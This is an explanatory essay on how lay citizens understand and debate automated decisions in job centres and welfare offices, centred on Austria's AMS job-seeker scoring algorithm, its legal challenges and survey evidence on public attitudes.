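# How lay citizens understand and debate automated decisions in employment and welfare services

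## Automated decisions in job centres and welfare offices, and how citizens are consulted on them

Public employment services and welfare agencies in many countries use software to help decide who gets support or money and whom investigators should visit. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or recommends one to an official. Some of these systems use machine learning to find patterns in past cases, while others apply rules written in advance. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, typically a job-seeker or benefit claimant. The caseworker, more often called a "counsellor" in employment offices, is the official who deals with that person and may or may not follow the software.

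Most people subject to these decisions are lay citizens, meaning they have no training in building or analysing algorithms, though they may be experts in other fields. Most caseworkers, members of parliament and taxpayers who fund the agencies are lay citizens too. Researchers and public bodies have begun to ask lay citizens what they think of these systems and whether agencies should use them at all. Their answers may well depend on which system the organisers describe and how they ask about it, so both need explaining first.

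Public social services turn to software because money is scarce, demand for help is growing, and they hope it will allocate that help more efficiently and objectively, according to Ahrweiler in *Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services*, a 2025 edited volume with case studies from nine countries. She and her co-authors add that every selection procedure favours some groups, with or without a computer, because a service that cannot give everything to everyone has to prefer some applicants to others. Talk of "bias" tends to obscure this. Countries differ in whom they favour and in whom they regard as needy or deserving.

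### Three uses of the software

Job-seeker scoring means using personal data to estimate how likely an unemployed person is to find work, to help decide what support to offer. Estonia's unemployment service uses such a model, and Triin Vihalemm and colleagues discuss its introduction in a chapter of Ahrweiler's volume. An earlier Dutch model, the Work Profiler, calculates the probability that a person will stay unemployed over the next 12 months. *Time to Question if We Should*, a paper by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues that grew out of a 2020 workshop on such tools, explains that the Dutch service could not afford face-to-face help for everyone and used the score to decide whom to see first.

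Eligibility assessment determines whether an applicant currently meets the conditions for a benefit. Iran's Targeted Subsidies Plan, another case in Ahrweiler's volume, is a large example in which the state has to decide which households receive payments.

Some software flags welfare claims that may be fraudulent, and staff then investigate them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for instance, has used a machine-learning model to pick out suspicious applications for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age, for staff to review.

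These uses go wrong in different ways. An eligibility decision has a right answer, at least in principle, because the law states the conditions and the applicant either meets them or does not. An appeal can therefore show that the software made a mistake. A job-seeker's score is a forecast, and no document the job-seeker provides could prove that a 30% chance should have been 45%. Whether a claimant has cheated is a matter of fact, but the software flags claimants because they resemble past cases, and false alarms harm honest claimants.

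### How the Austrian AMS algorithm worked

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), developed a system for scoring job-seekers in the second half of the 2010s and planned to make it compulsory for its counsellors from 1 January 2021, but it never went into regular use. Its official name was Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), roughly "labour market chances assistance system", but most people call it "the AMS algorithm". Researchers often study it, partly because much of its arithmetic is public. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), written for Synthesis Forschung, the Viennese firm that built the model, sets out the variables, the thresholds and one complete equation. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) later used the system in *Better Together?* to study how lay people judge such software alone and in groups.

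The calculation uses records from the AMS's own database. Its inputs are gender, age, citizenship, education, health impairments, care obligations, occupation, the regional labour market and the person's career over the previous four years. Each has a few coarse categories. Age has three (under 30, 30 to 49, 50 and over), citizenship has three (Austria, the rest of the EU, elsewhere), and occupation has two (production and services). The career variable combines four facts: whether the person spent at least 75% of the period in unsubsidised work, in how many of the four years they registered as unemployed, whether any of those spells lasted 180 days or more, and what kind of AMS programme they attended. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court, listed some of the factors the system leaves out: motivation, the capacity to help oneself, addiction, debt and housing.

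Since every variable is a category, the whole model can be written as one table, with a row for each possible combination of attributes. Everyone in the same row gets the same score. Holl and colleagues put the table's length at 81,000 rows. Multiplying out all the categories would give 108,000, but the model is designed to count care obligations only for women.

Logistic regression assigns a probability to each row. It works like a points system. Everybody starts with a constant, and each attribute adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, called its coefficient. The total, *s*, can be any number, so a last step converts it to a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where e is about 2.718. A total of zero gives 50%, a large positive total gives a probability close to 100%, and a large negative total gives one close to 0%. A computer finds the coefficients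 that would have made the known outcomes of past cases most probable. For the 2018 model, those cases were from 2015 and 2016.

People have to choose what counts as a good outcome, and the AMS and Synthesis settled on two definitions. Short-term success means at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the seven months after the calculation, and long-term success means at least 180 days of work within two years. Each definition has its own equation. There are further versions for people with limited records (the young, recent migrants and people with interrupted careers) and for people who remain unemployed, whose chances the system recalculates every three months for the first two years.

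The algorithm then uses the two probabilities to sort people into three groups. People with a short-term chance above 66% are in the high group, those with a long-term chance below 25% are in the low group, and everyone else is in the middle group. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report on the end of the legal dispute, the AMS intended to give the middle group the most support because it believed extra help would make more difference there.

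In the last step, the counsellor was to discuss the result with the job-seeker and settle on a support plan. Counsellors could overwrite the classification, though Schmude and colleagues note that they would have had to give a reason. If the job-seeker disagreed with the counsellor's view of their chances, the counsellor had to record this in the support agreement.

### One job-seeker, worked through

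Eva M. is a fictional 38-year-old Austrian citizen who has completed an apprenticeship and works in services. She was employed for more than three-quarters of the past four years and registered as unemployed once, for less than six months, without attending a course. She has no health impairment or care obligations and lives in a district with a good labour market.

In the published short-term equation, everyone starts at 0.10. Eva loses 0.14 for being a woman and 0.13 for her age, and gains 0.28 for the apprenticeship and 0.65 for her one earlier spell of unemployment. Her other attributes are the reference categories, which add nothing. Her total of 0.76 converts to a 68% chance of working 90 days in the next seven months, which puts her in the high group.

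If she has a child to look after, the model subtracts 0.15 points for care obligations. Her total falls to 0.61 and her chance to 65%, which takes her out of the high group. A man with the same record has a 71% chance with or without a child, because the model does not count his care obligations.

| Eva's profile with one change | Total points | Short-term chance | High group? |
|---|---|---|---|
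| No change | 0.76 | 68% | Yes |
| Has care obligations | 0.61 | 65% | No |
| Is a man (with or without care obligations) | 0.90 | 71% | Yes |
| Is over 50 | 0.19 | 55% | No |
| Has a health impairment | 0.09 | 52% | No |
| Lives in a type 4 labour market district | −0.07 | 48% | No |

Place matters more in this equation than gender, age or health. Registering as unemployed in three or four of the past four years adds 1.98 points, more than anything else, presumably because it picks out seasonal workers who lose their jobs every autumn and get them back in spring. Having attended an AMS programme lowers the score. Counsellors tend to send people on courses when they are already struggling, so the lower score is not evidence that the courses do harm. The coefficients describe which attributes were associated with finding work in 2015 and 2016, but they do not identify the causes.

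Holl and colleagues published only the short-term equation, so outsiders can check who reaches the high group but cannot recalculate who falls into the low one. If Eva had a child, she would almost certainly be placed in the middle group, which was to get the most support. This complicates the usual complaint about the system, because the deduction for mothers would have made help more likely at the upper threshold. The deduction harms women at the lower threshold, where it can push them out of the middle group and away from the more expensive training.

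Holl and colleagues report that, for people with complete records at the start of their unemployment, 85% of the model's predictions in the low range and 80% of those in the high range came true. These figures partly reflect how the ranges are defined. The low range covers people with less than a 25% chance of success, so more than three in four of them will fail if the model's probabilities are at all reliable. A hit rate above 75% in that range is therefore a sign that the probabilities were roughly right. A better test of how well the model could distinguish between people at that stage is how many it placed in the low and high ranges. Of 440,000 such cases, it placed 4% in the low range and 32% in the high range.

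Four per cent of 440,000 is about 17,600 cases. If 15% of those predictions were wrong, then in about 2,600 cases the person found work despite a low predicted chance. The share of people in the low range also rose with the length of unemployment, to 45% of those still unemployed after 12 months and 65% after 24 months.

### What people argued for and against it

Delobelle and colleagues list three official aims, which were to make counselling more efficient and effective, to get better results from training, and to standardise the distribution of funds so that it would be less arbitrary. The third aim bears most directly on fairness, because without a common standard a job-seeker's training may depend on which counsellor is on duty. A consistent procedure arguably treats people more fairly than individual impressions do, and is easier to inspect. The AMS could also say that it had long used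 attributes such as age to define target groups for its programmes, so the model mostly formalised existing practice. In its brochure *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), the responsible ministry, BMASGK, promised that an outside research institute would observe the introduction and report regularly, so that the agency could fix problems quickly.

Critics concentrated on discrimination. The equation deducts points for being a woman, being over 50, having a health impairment or being a citizen of a non-EU country (only 0.05 for the last), and the deductions add up. In the published figures, 39% of men but only 21% of women start in the high range. Delobelle and colleagues report particular concern about women with a migration background, who were especially likely to get a low classification. A defender can answer that the model only measures a disadvantage that employers create,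 and that an agency needs to know about a disadvantage to correct it. This seems right, but it makes the system's fairness depend almost wholly on what the agency does with each group, and the plan was to spend less on expensive training for the low group.

Leaving sensitive attributes out of a model does not obviously make it fairer. The employment service in Flanders omits citizenship from its scoring model, but the model misclassifies people of foreign origin as high-risk more often than others because variables such as language skills act as proxies for origin.

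Critics also worried about the counsellors, whom they expected to defer to the score even though the AMS described it as a second opinion. They had a precedent in Poland, which used a job-seeker profiling system until 2019. Staff there accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases, sometimes when they knew it to be wrong. High agreement does not by itself prove that staff had stopped using their own judgement, since a good system would also produce it, but it is hard to explain otherwise why they knowingly accepted wrong profiles. Austrian counsellors were to see a single score with very little explanation, which would have given them few grounds for disagreeing. Delobelle and colleagues also point out a tension in the official case for the system, which was supposed to be more neutral than human discretion but relied on that discretion to correct its mistakes.

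In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) place the algorithm in a longer history of austerity, in which employment offices came under pressure to save money and to make unemployed people responsible for their own situation. Better data would not answer this criticism, because someone who objects to rationing help by expected return will object just as much when the score is accurate.

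### The ban and the court case

None of these arguments stopped the system directly. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the AMS from running it from the following January unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. Its main ground was that parliament had never authorised this kind of profiling precisely enough. The statutes set out the agency's general tasks, and the authority thought that a calculated prediction about a person went beyond them. It also relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Counsellors formally made the final decision, but the authority pointed out that only internal guidelines required this and that some counsellors might simply adopt the score.

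The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court sided with it in December 2020, holding that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human involvement. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set that ruling aside in December 2023. Earlier that month, the Court of Justice of the European Union had decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws on it heavily. The Austrian judges applied the same reasoning to job-seekers, holding that the calculation is an automated decision if the calculated chance largely determines a person's group, even when a counsellor signs off on the result. The lower court had not examined whether it did, so the case was sent back.

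On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court concluded that counsellors had real authority to override the result and could draw on additional information. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, leaving the data protection authority only an extraordinary one. As of 2026, this is the latest known ruling in the case.

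The court's ruling came too late for the algorithm itself. In autumn 2020 the AMS had to delete the data and nearly everything it had developed, a loss that its head, Johannes Kopf, put at around 2.5 million euros. VOL.AT quotes him as ruling out a revival because too much time had passed and one would probably now use AI instead of regression. The deletion also means that the court judged the counsellors' independence on the basis of guidelines and training, since nobody has observed what Austrian counsellors would have done with the score in their daily work, with people waiting to be seen.

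### Ways of consulting citizens

Agencies and researchers have several formats for finding out what the public thinks of automated decision systems, and these produce quite different kinds of results. Several involve deliberation, which is discussion in which people give reasons, hear objections and may change their minds before deciding. A mini-public is a small group, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, that learns about an issue and then deliberates on it. Citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies and the groups that meet for deliberative polls are all mini-publics.

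| Format | Who takes part | For how long | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Hundreds or thousands of people, ideally a random sample | Minutes | Percentages for and against |
| Focus group | A handful of people whom the researcher selects, often for a shared background | One or two hours | A record of arguments and reactions |
| Citizens' jury | Roughly 12 to 30 people, usually chosen by lot | Several days, with witnesses | A reasoned answer to a set question |
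| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often several hundred people | A questionnaire, a day or more of informed discussion, the questionnaire again | A measure of how opinions changed |
| Citizens' assembly | A larger group, usually chosen by lot | Several sessions, often over weeks or months | Recommendations with votes |
| Co-design | Future users or decision subjects, together with designers | One workshop or a series | Requirements, sketches or a prototype |

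A survey measures what people think given what they already know, which for the AMS algorithm may be a headline or nothing at all. A deliberative poll estimates what a similar group would think after learning more. It can measure how far opinions moved, though it can't always identify why. A jury explains its reasons, but twenty people are too few to estimate national opinion from their vote. Focus groups show how people argue but are poorly suited to measuring how many people hold each view.

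In practice, researchers use these labels loosely. Schmude and colleagues describe their focus groups as a way to implement mini-publics, although each group had three to five members and some consisted entirely of domain experts or of decision subjects. The design is reasonable for observing how people reason, but it is much smaller in scale than a jury.

Participants in a co-design workshop usually start from the assumption that somebody will build a system and discuss what it should be like, whereas a jury can say that the system should not exist. Co-design also depends heavily on who takes part. The 2020 workshop that Delobelle and colleagues report on brought together 37 researchers, developers, public servants and representatives of civil society and industry to discuss tools for the unemployed. Their list of participants mentions no job-seekers, and they planned two further workshops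 to fill the gap, one with people who had dealt with employment services and one with counsellors. Ahrweiler and colleagues made an effort to reach vulnerable people and held co-design sessions in "safe spaces" that monastic communities helped to run.

### Should lay citizens have a say?

The democratic case for consulting citizens begins with the choices built into systems like the Austrian one. Statistics cannot determine that the low group's threshold should be 25% rather than 20%, that care should count for mothers but not fathers, or that people in the middle deserve the most help. Ahrweiler calls such choices value decisions about who deserves what and why. Statisticians have no more authority on these questions than other citizens. Schmude and colleagues build on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who understood deliberation as an exchange of arguments that others can examine and their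 authors can defend. They also cite Theresa Züger and Hadi Asghari, who hold that AI in public institutions must be shown to benefit the public. In their view, such a system must be justifiable, respect equality, be open to validation and be technically secure, and it should result from deliberation or co-design.

A more practical argument for consultation is that people subject to these decisions know things the database leaves out, such as why a CV has a gap or how a hurried counsellor treats a number on a screen. This favours consulting job-seekers in particular, which can conflict with the argument from democracy, because a jury of twenty that mirrors the adult population might contain only one unemployed person.

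Advocates of participation sometimes underestimate the case for leaving the design to experts and elected officials. Few lay people can tell whether a coefficient is well estimated or whether an 85% hit rate is good, and a mistaken impression on such a point can sway a whole discussion. Voters can remove a minister, and a claimant can take an agency to court, but no one can hold twenty volunteers on a panel responsible for a bad recommendation. Whoever runs the panel also chooses the question, the witnesses and the briefing material, and so may get the answer they wanted. Group discussion can also suffer from problems such as groupthink, where members avoid disagreement to preserve harmony, as Schmude and colleagues acknowledge.

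The Austrian case gives some support to both sides. A regulator and the courts checked the system without a citizens' panel, and the regulator mainly demanded a proper statute, which would be a decision by elected representatives. On the other hand, experts designed the system and officials approved it, and they explained little about why they made the choices that critics later found most objectionable. Judges could decide whether the law permitted the scoring but had no mandate to consider whether it was a sensible way to treat unemployed people.

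The disagreement is about who should make decisions that are partly technical and partly about what the unemployed are owed. Few people on either side want a citizens' jury to estimate coefficients or engineers to settle what the unemployed are owed. Whether the law requires an agency to consult anyone is a separate question from whether consulting is wise. Much of the disagreement is empirical. If people without technical training cannot understand a points system like the one that scored Eva M., or if discussion only hardens their existing beliefs, the democratic argument for consulting them is much weaker, however attractive it is in principle.

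## What people know and think before anything is explained

Few people in the UK know that software may help decide who gets a benefit. In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 UK residents about eight uses of artificial intelligence for their national survey *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, the lowest figure of the eight, while 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition by the police. These figures deserve more confidence than those of an ordinary online poll because the survey panel recruits its members at random, 62% of the people invited took part, and those who were not online could answer by telephone.

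Older British polls also found low awareness, but they are hard to compare over time. In April 2018 YouGov polled 2,074 adults for a report by the RSA, a charity, and found that 32% knew AI was used to make decisions in general, 14% knew of automated decision systems in the workplace and 9% knew of them in criminal justice. In July 2020 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, found that 38% did not know that algorithmic systems supported decisions using personal data. The difference between 68% unaware in 2018 and 38% in 2020 is probably due to the CDEI's broader question more than to growing awareness, since an "algorithmic system" that uses personal data could be an ordinary credit check.

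Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds* reports the newest figure, from a 2026 survey in which 75% of 1,000 adults could not name a single way the government was using AI. Appian, a company that sells automation software, paid for the survey, and naming an example unprompted is harder than recognising one from a list. But people can easily say they have heard of something when they haven't, so the 18% may be too high.

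People say they know more about AI in general. In a 2025 survey across OECD countries, 40% of respondents said they understood AI well enough to explain it to somebody else, and another 50% said they had a general idea of it, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). Self-reported understanding can differ a good deal from how people do when tested. Knowing how to use a chatbot also does little to help a job-seeker understand a points system like the Austrian one, which many people might not call AI.

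People subject to automated decisions may be no better able than anyone else to notice the software. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked people about their personal experience of chatbots but not of its other examples, because it expected them to find it hard to say whether an automated system had ever assessed them.

### First reactions to software in welfare offices

People give opinions on systems they have never heard of. In the same British survey, 47% thought AI for assessing benefit eligibility would be beneficial and 59% were concerned about it. These were separate questions, and at least 6% of respondents must have given both answers, since the shares add up to 106%. Respondents were far more positive about facial recognition in policing, with 91% seeing a benefit and 39% concerned.

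Respondents could also pick benefits and worries from a list. For welfare eligibility, 52% chose faster and easier decisions, 43% chose savings and 39% chose less human error. The most common worries were that staff would rely on the technology over their own judgement (60%), that it would not account for individual differences (60%) and that nobody could see how it reached decisions (54%). The worry about individual differences largely applies to the Austrian model.

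Concern about this use rose from 44% in the 2022/23 survey to 59% two years later. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats such comparisons as indicative, because the two surveys had different respondents and only the later one covered Northern Ireland. Concern rose for every use that appeared in both surveys, so some of the increase probably reflects concern about AI in general. General attitudes to AI seem to have changed less, though over a different period. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, the share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

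Opinion on using AI in welfare services is split internationally, and many people are undecided. In the OECD's 2024 Risks That Matter survey, 40% of respondents thought using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were uncertain. Fewer than half (44%) were confident that governments would use AI to assess benefit applications only when doing so was safe and trustworthy.

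The OECD's 2025 survey asked how confident people were that government agencies using AI would meet six expectations. Respondents expected efficiency more often than fairness.

| Expectation of government agencies using AI | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
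| Openness about how and where they use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

None of the six items had the confidence of a majority, and 35% of respondents were confident in none of them. A British poll for the innovation foundation Nesta found a similar division. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 40% of more than 2,000 adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% considered AI dangerous and did not want the public sector to use it.

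People who are more likely to need benefits tend to view AI in welfare less favourably. In Britain, people on low incomes were more likely to think the concerns outweigh the advantages, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender, education, digital skills and awareness. Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned about the use of AI in welfare, compared with 59% overall. The OECD found more scepticism among people with less education, people with money worries and people who feel they may face discrimination. National averages therefore probably overstate support for these systems among the people subject to their decisions.

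### A job-seeker scenario in three countries

In *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024) gave respondents short invented stories to read. A one-line question about "AI for welfare" would have left them to imagine the system for themselves. In October and November 2021, 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden read three of the stories. Between 15% and 17% of those invited took part, which is normal for online panels but well below the British survey's response rate.

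The employment story is close to the Austrian plan. Job-seekers answer 20 questions, software scores their chances of being hired, and the score puts them into groups that receive different training and support. In the child welfare story, software estimates the risk that a child will come to harm at home, using facts such as the parents' history of drug abuse, their income and the local crime rate. The result automatically triggers measures such as a home visit by social workers. The last story is about police facial recognition that often picks out the wrong person.

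After each story, respondents rated three statements about it from 1 (completely disagree) to 4 (completely agree). The researchers averaged the three ratings, so a score above 2.5 leans towards approval.

| Country | Job-seeker scoring | Child welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.47 | 2.79 |
| Sweden | 2.35 | 2.90 |
| Estonia | 2.27 | 2.85 |

In all three countries the average for job-seeker scoring is below the midpoint and the average for child welfare is above it. The averages differ more by the software's purpose than by country. The gap between the two stories is 0.32 points in Germany, 0.55 in Sweden and 0.58 in Estonia, while the widest gap between countries is 0.20. Perhaps people think that protecting a child justifies methods they would not accept for sorting the unemployed. But the stories differ in several respects, including what happens after the calculation, so the survey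 cannot isolate the reason.

A press release on the study, carried by the German science news service idw, describes Estonians and Swedes as more positive about automation than Germans and suggests culture and trust in authorities as possible causes. The study found this pattern for child welfare but not for job-seekers, where Germans were the most favourable and Estonians, whose unemployment service uses its own scoring model, were the least. The differences between countries are statistically reliable but probably too small to support a theory of national character.

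### What people give up when they have to choose

Respondents can say transparency is important without having to give anything up for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute told its respondents that AI can be faster and more accurate than people but that its decisions are sometimes impossible to explain, then asked what they preferred. In response, 62% said a decision should always come with an explanation, including many who wanted humans to make the decisions, and only 8% put accuracy above explanation.

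German respondents behaved quite differently when they had to choose between complete systems. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with more than 3,000 people. The software in these experiments predicts burglaries or skin cancer, so the results may not carry over to job centres.

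Each participant made ten choices. Every time, they saw two versions of an algorithm and could pick either one or no algorithm at all. The versions differed in four features:

- **Involvement:** stakeholders have no say, give their opinion, or must consent.
- **Transparency:** only the software company understands the system, the organisation using it understands its general logic, or independent experts test it thoroughly.
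- **Effectiveness:** the system correctly predicts 5, 10 or 15 out of every 100 burglaries.
- **Cost:** each household pays 6, 12 or 18 euros a year.

From thousands of such choices, the researchers estimated how many points each feature was worth to the average participant. A system's points add up to its utility, much as Eva M.'s attributes added up to her total in the Austrian model. The formula that turned her total into a probability also turns the difference between two systems' utilities into the predicted share of people who choose the first, among those who choose either one.

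Each additional burglary predicted per 100 added about 0.15 points. Letting the police understand the system's general logic added roughly 0.68 points, the same as predicting 4.5 more burglaries. On these figures, a system that predicts 10 burglaries per 100 but that nobody outside the company understands would beat an otherwise identical one that predicts 5 and that the police understand, by about 52% to 48%. If the first system predicted 15, it would win by about 70% to 30%.

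The second experiment, with 2,661 participants, repeated the burglary test and added one on skin cancer. Some participants saw detection rates of 5% to 15% and others 85% to 95%. People gave up independent testing in exchange for an improvement of about 4 percentage points at the low rates and a little over 6 at the high ones. König and colleagues conclude that citizens are unlikely to do much to restrain officials who care mainly about performance, so transparency rules are needed.

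That conclusion may be somewhat too strong. Participants valued basic insight by the police about as highly as thorough testing by independent experts, although independent testing is a much better safeguard. They were also no more likely to reject software that caught 5% to 15% of cases than software that caught 85% to 95%. It seems they did not know what a good detection rate was and preferred the higher number on the screen.

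The experiments also left out false alarms to keep the task simple. Software can raise its detection rate by flagging more people, which in a benefit fraud check means investigating more honest claimants. A participant who saw only the share of fraudsters caught would have no reason to hesitate about choosing software with a higher rate. König and colleagues expect people to care more about transparency when an algorithm has harmed them.

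The British and German answers are less contradictory than they look, because someone could reasonably want an explanation of a decision about them much more than an expert's audit of the system. The German question also gave a figure for the sacrifice, which the British question described only in general terms.

### Trust in the state and the feeling of control

An experiment in Britain did include welfare. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had participants read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions. In some versions people ran the service, and in others AI did part of the work. The AI versions stressed either the efficiency of AI or one of three dangers: that officials cannot assess how the system decides, that the state comes to depend on it and cannot go back, or that citizens cannot contest the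 result. In a factorial experiment like this one, researchers systematically vary parts of a description so that they can attribute differences in the answers to those parts.

Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the text mentioned one of the dangers, both fell sharply in all three fields. This drop is not very surprising, because few people would welcome a decision they cannot contest, and it does not show that the public already believes welfare software is like that. The weaker sense of control under the favourable description is more interesting, because it suggests that an agency can truthfully advertise shorter waiting times and gain some trust, yet still leave people feeling they have less say.

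In 2022, Schmager, Grøder and colleagues showed 20 people in Norway an interactive prototype of an AI-supported service for NAV, the national welfare agency, and interviewed them about it (*Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, 2024). The interviewees were generally positive because they already trusted the government and saw a fair balance between what individuals and society would gain. They were also reassured that humans stayed involved and that they could learn about the process, the data and the model's logic.

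Schmager and colleagues interpret this through the idea of a social contract, in which people accept the state's authority in return for benefits that only a state can provide. In effect, the interviewees could judge the institution that would run the model instead of the model itself. This is sensible for people who cannot check the model, provided that the institution deserves their trust. The prototype already had human oversight and explanations, so the interviews do not show how people would have reacted to a worse design. The sample of twenty people is also too small to represent Norway.

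In the OECD's 2025 survey, more than 40% of people in Norway had low confidence in their government's use of AI, as in Estonia and the United Kingdom. The OECD found that individuals who trust their government expect more from its AI, but that high-trust countries are not consistently more optimistic than low-trust ones. A Norwegian who trusts the authorities may be more hopeful than one who doesn't, yet less hopeful than a typical Korean, because countries differ in other ways too. People who are content with their officials may see less reason to bring in software, though the survey does not test this.

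The OECD also asked about AI in government agencies in general, while the 20 interviewees were asked about a particular service run by an agency they knew. In the OECD's analysis, confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately predicted optimism best, ahead of trust in the national government. Optimism may also increase that confidence, since people who already like AI may find it easier to believe that someone is regulating it well.

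British agencies can count on much less goodwill. *Government must do more than lean on AI to restore public trust* (2026) reports a survey by Deloitte and the think-tank Re:State in which net trust in the British state to deliver the outcomes people want was −50%. An agency in that position would probably have to defend its system on the details, which lay citizens find hardest to judge.

### What people reason from when they lack facts

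People can draw on their own experience with public offices. Someone who has had to enter the same details on three government websites has some reason to expect the same problem on another. *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests*, published by Computing, reports a 2026 poll in which nearly a third of respondents said that digitisation had made the need to repeat information worse, 36% said it had made no difference and about a fifth said it had helped. Respondents were more positive about online information and booking appointments. The OECD finds that people who are satisfied with administrative services tend to trust the civil service more, so such experiences probably also affect views of AI through trust.

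Media coverage largely determines which systems people have heard of. Driverless cars and police facial recognition are in the news, but software for assessing benefits mostly is not. But coverage does not determine people's opinions, since the British public is very favourable to one of these two technologies and wary of the other.

Scandals may have a more definite effect. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the authorities used an algorithm that disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background, and wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud. In the British Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran local branches. That software did not involve AI, but people who remember the scandal have learned that an institution may believe its computer over an honest person, which is relevant to any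 automated fraud check. The OECD thinks earlier failures partly explain public resistance. This is plausible, although its survey did not ask people which stories they had in mind.

People also compare the software with the official it would assist or replace. König and colleagues cite research by Miller and Keiser (2021) in which people who had experienced discrimination by human decision-makers were more accepting of algorithms, apparently because they expected algorithms to be fairer. Kaun and colleagues cite a Dutch study by Helberger and others (2020) in which most participants considered automated decisions fairer than human ones.

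This seems to conflict with the finding that people who fear discrimination are more sceptical of AI in government. The difference may depend on what respondents compare AI with. If they are asked only whether AI worries them, they supply their own alternative, and some may picture a patient official with plenty of time. If they are asked to compare the software with an official who has treated them badly before, the software can look like an improvement.

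### Do these surveys measure anything except their wording?

A sceptic could reasonably argue from the British figures that most of these answers are not opinions at all. Only 18% had heard of AI for assessing benefits, yet 59% were concerned about it. Even if everyone who had heard of it was concerned, 41% of the sample were concerned without having heard of it before the survey. They make up more than two-thirds of those who were concerned.

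Small differences in a question can also produce very different results. In the 2025/26 public engagement survey by DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, 79% of adults were comfortable with the public sector using the data it collects to make better decisions and deliver services. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 63% were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. An official could truthfully describe the Austrian algorithm in either way. The two questions do differ in substance, since a person might still decide in the first, but respondents with only seconds to answer may react mainly to "better" in one and "AI" in the other. The OECD warns against treating its own survey results as fully informed, stable attitudes, and about a quarter of its respondents gave neutral or "don't know" answers.

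The sceptic is right about the exact percentages but wrong, I think, to dismiss the surveys altogether.

The share of people who saw a benefit varied widely across the eight uses in the British survey, from 36% for mental health chatbots to 91% for facial recognition, so people were not reacting only to the term "AI". Some patterns also persisted across both British surveys. Concern outweighed perceived benefit for welfare eligibility in each, and the preference for explanation over accuracy barely changed. In most OECD countries, people expect efficiency from government AI more readily than fairness.

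Because people's answers are sensitive to wording, experiments can vary the wording to learn what matters to them. Wuttke and colleagues varied their descriptions and found that being unable to contest a decision matters to people who had perhaps never considered the question. A quick reaction can still reflect a settled value, such as the belief that one should be able to argue with an official.

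First impressions also affect what people do. A claimant may learn about the software from two sentences in a letter and decide on that basis whether to cooperate, complain or appeal. A survey of uninformed people is arguably the right way to predict that reaction. It is a poor way to find out whether the public would accept a particular scoring system with a 25% threshold and a deduction for mothers, because respondents would first need to know about those features.

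## Explaining a decision system to people without technical training

Before people can judge a particular scoring system, someone has to explain it to them and decide what to leave out. Even the fairly simple Austrian model has more detail than most people would want to hear. Suppose Eva M., the fictional job-seeker from the Austrian example, has a child to look after. Her short-term chance is 65%, just too low for the high group. The AMS could tell her any of the following.

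| What is explained | What Eva could be told |
|---|---|
| The data | The AMS used its own records of her age, gender, education, health and last four years of work, and a model based on cases from 2015 and 2016. It did not consider her motivation or any debts. |
| The factors and their weights | One earlier spell of unemployment adds 0.65 points and an apprenticeship 0.28. Care obligations subtract 0.15, being a woman 0.14 and being aged 30 to 49 0.13. |
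| Her case, worked through | She starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.61, which converts to a 65% chance of 90 days' work within seven months. |
| What would have changed the result | Without care obligations, her chance would have been 68% and she would have been in the high group. |
| Who runs the system and why | The AMS runs it, Synthesis Forschung built it, and the AMS wants to give the most support to people in the middle group. |
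| How to object | She can tell her counsellor that she disagrees. The counsellor must record this and can overwrite the result, giving a reason. |

Researchers call an account of the whole system a global explanation and an account of one person's result a local explanation. They call the statement about care obligations a counterfactual, because it describes the result Eva would have had if one fact about her had been different.

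### What people ask when they can ask anything

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied what people want explained by letting 24 participants with little or no experience with algorithms ask questions. Six employment counsellors and six current or former jobseekers considered the AMS algorithm. The other twelve participants, mostly pensioners, considered a health wristband that raises the alarm when an elderly person falls.

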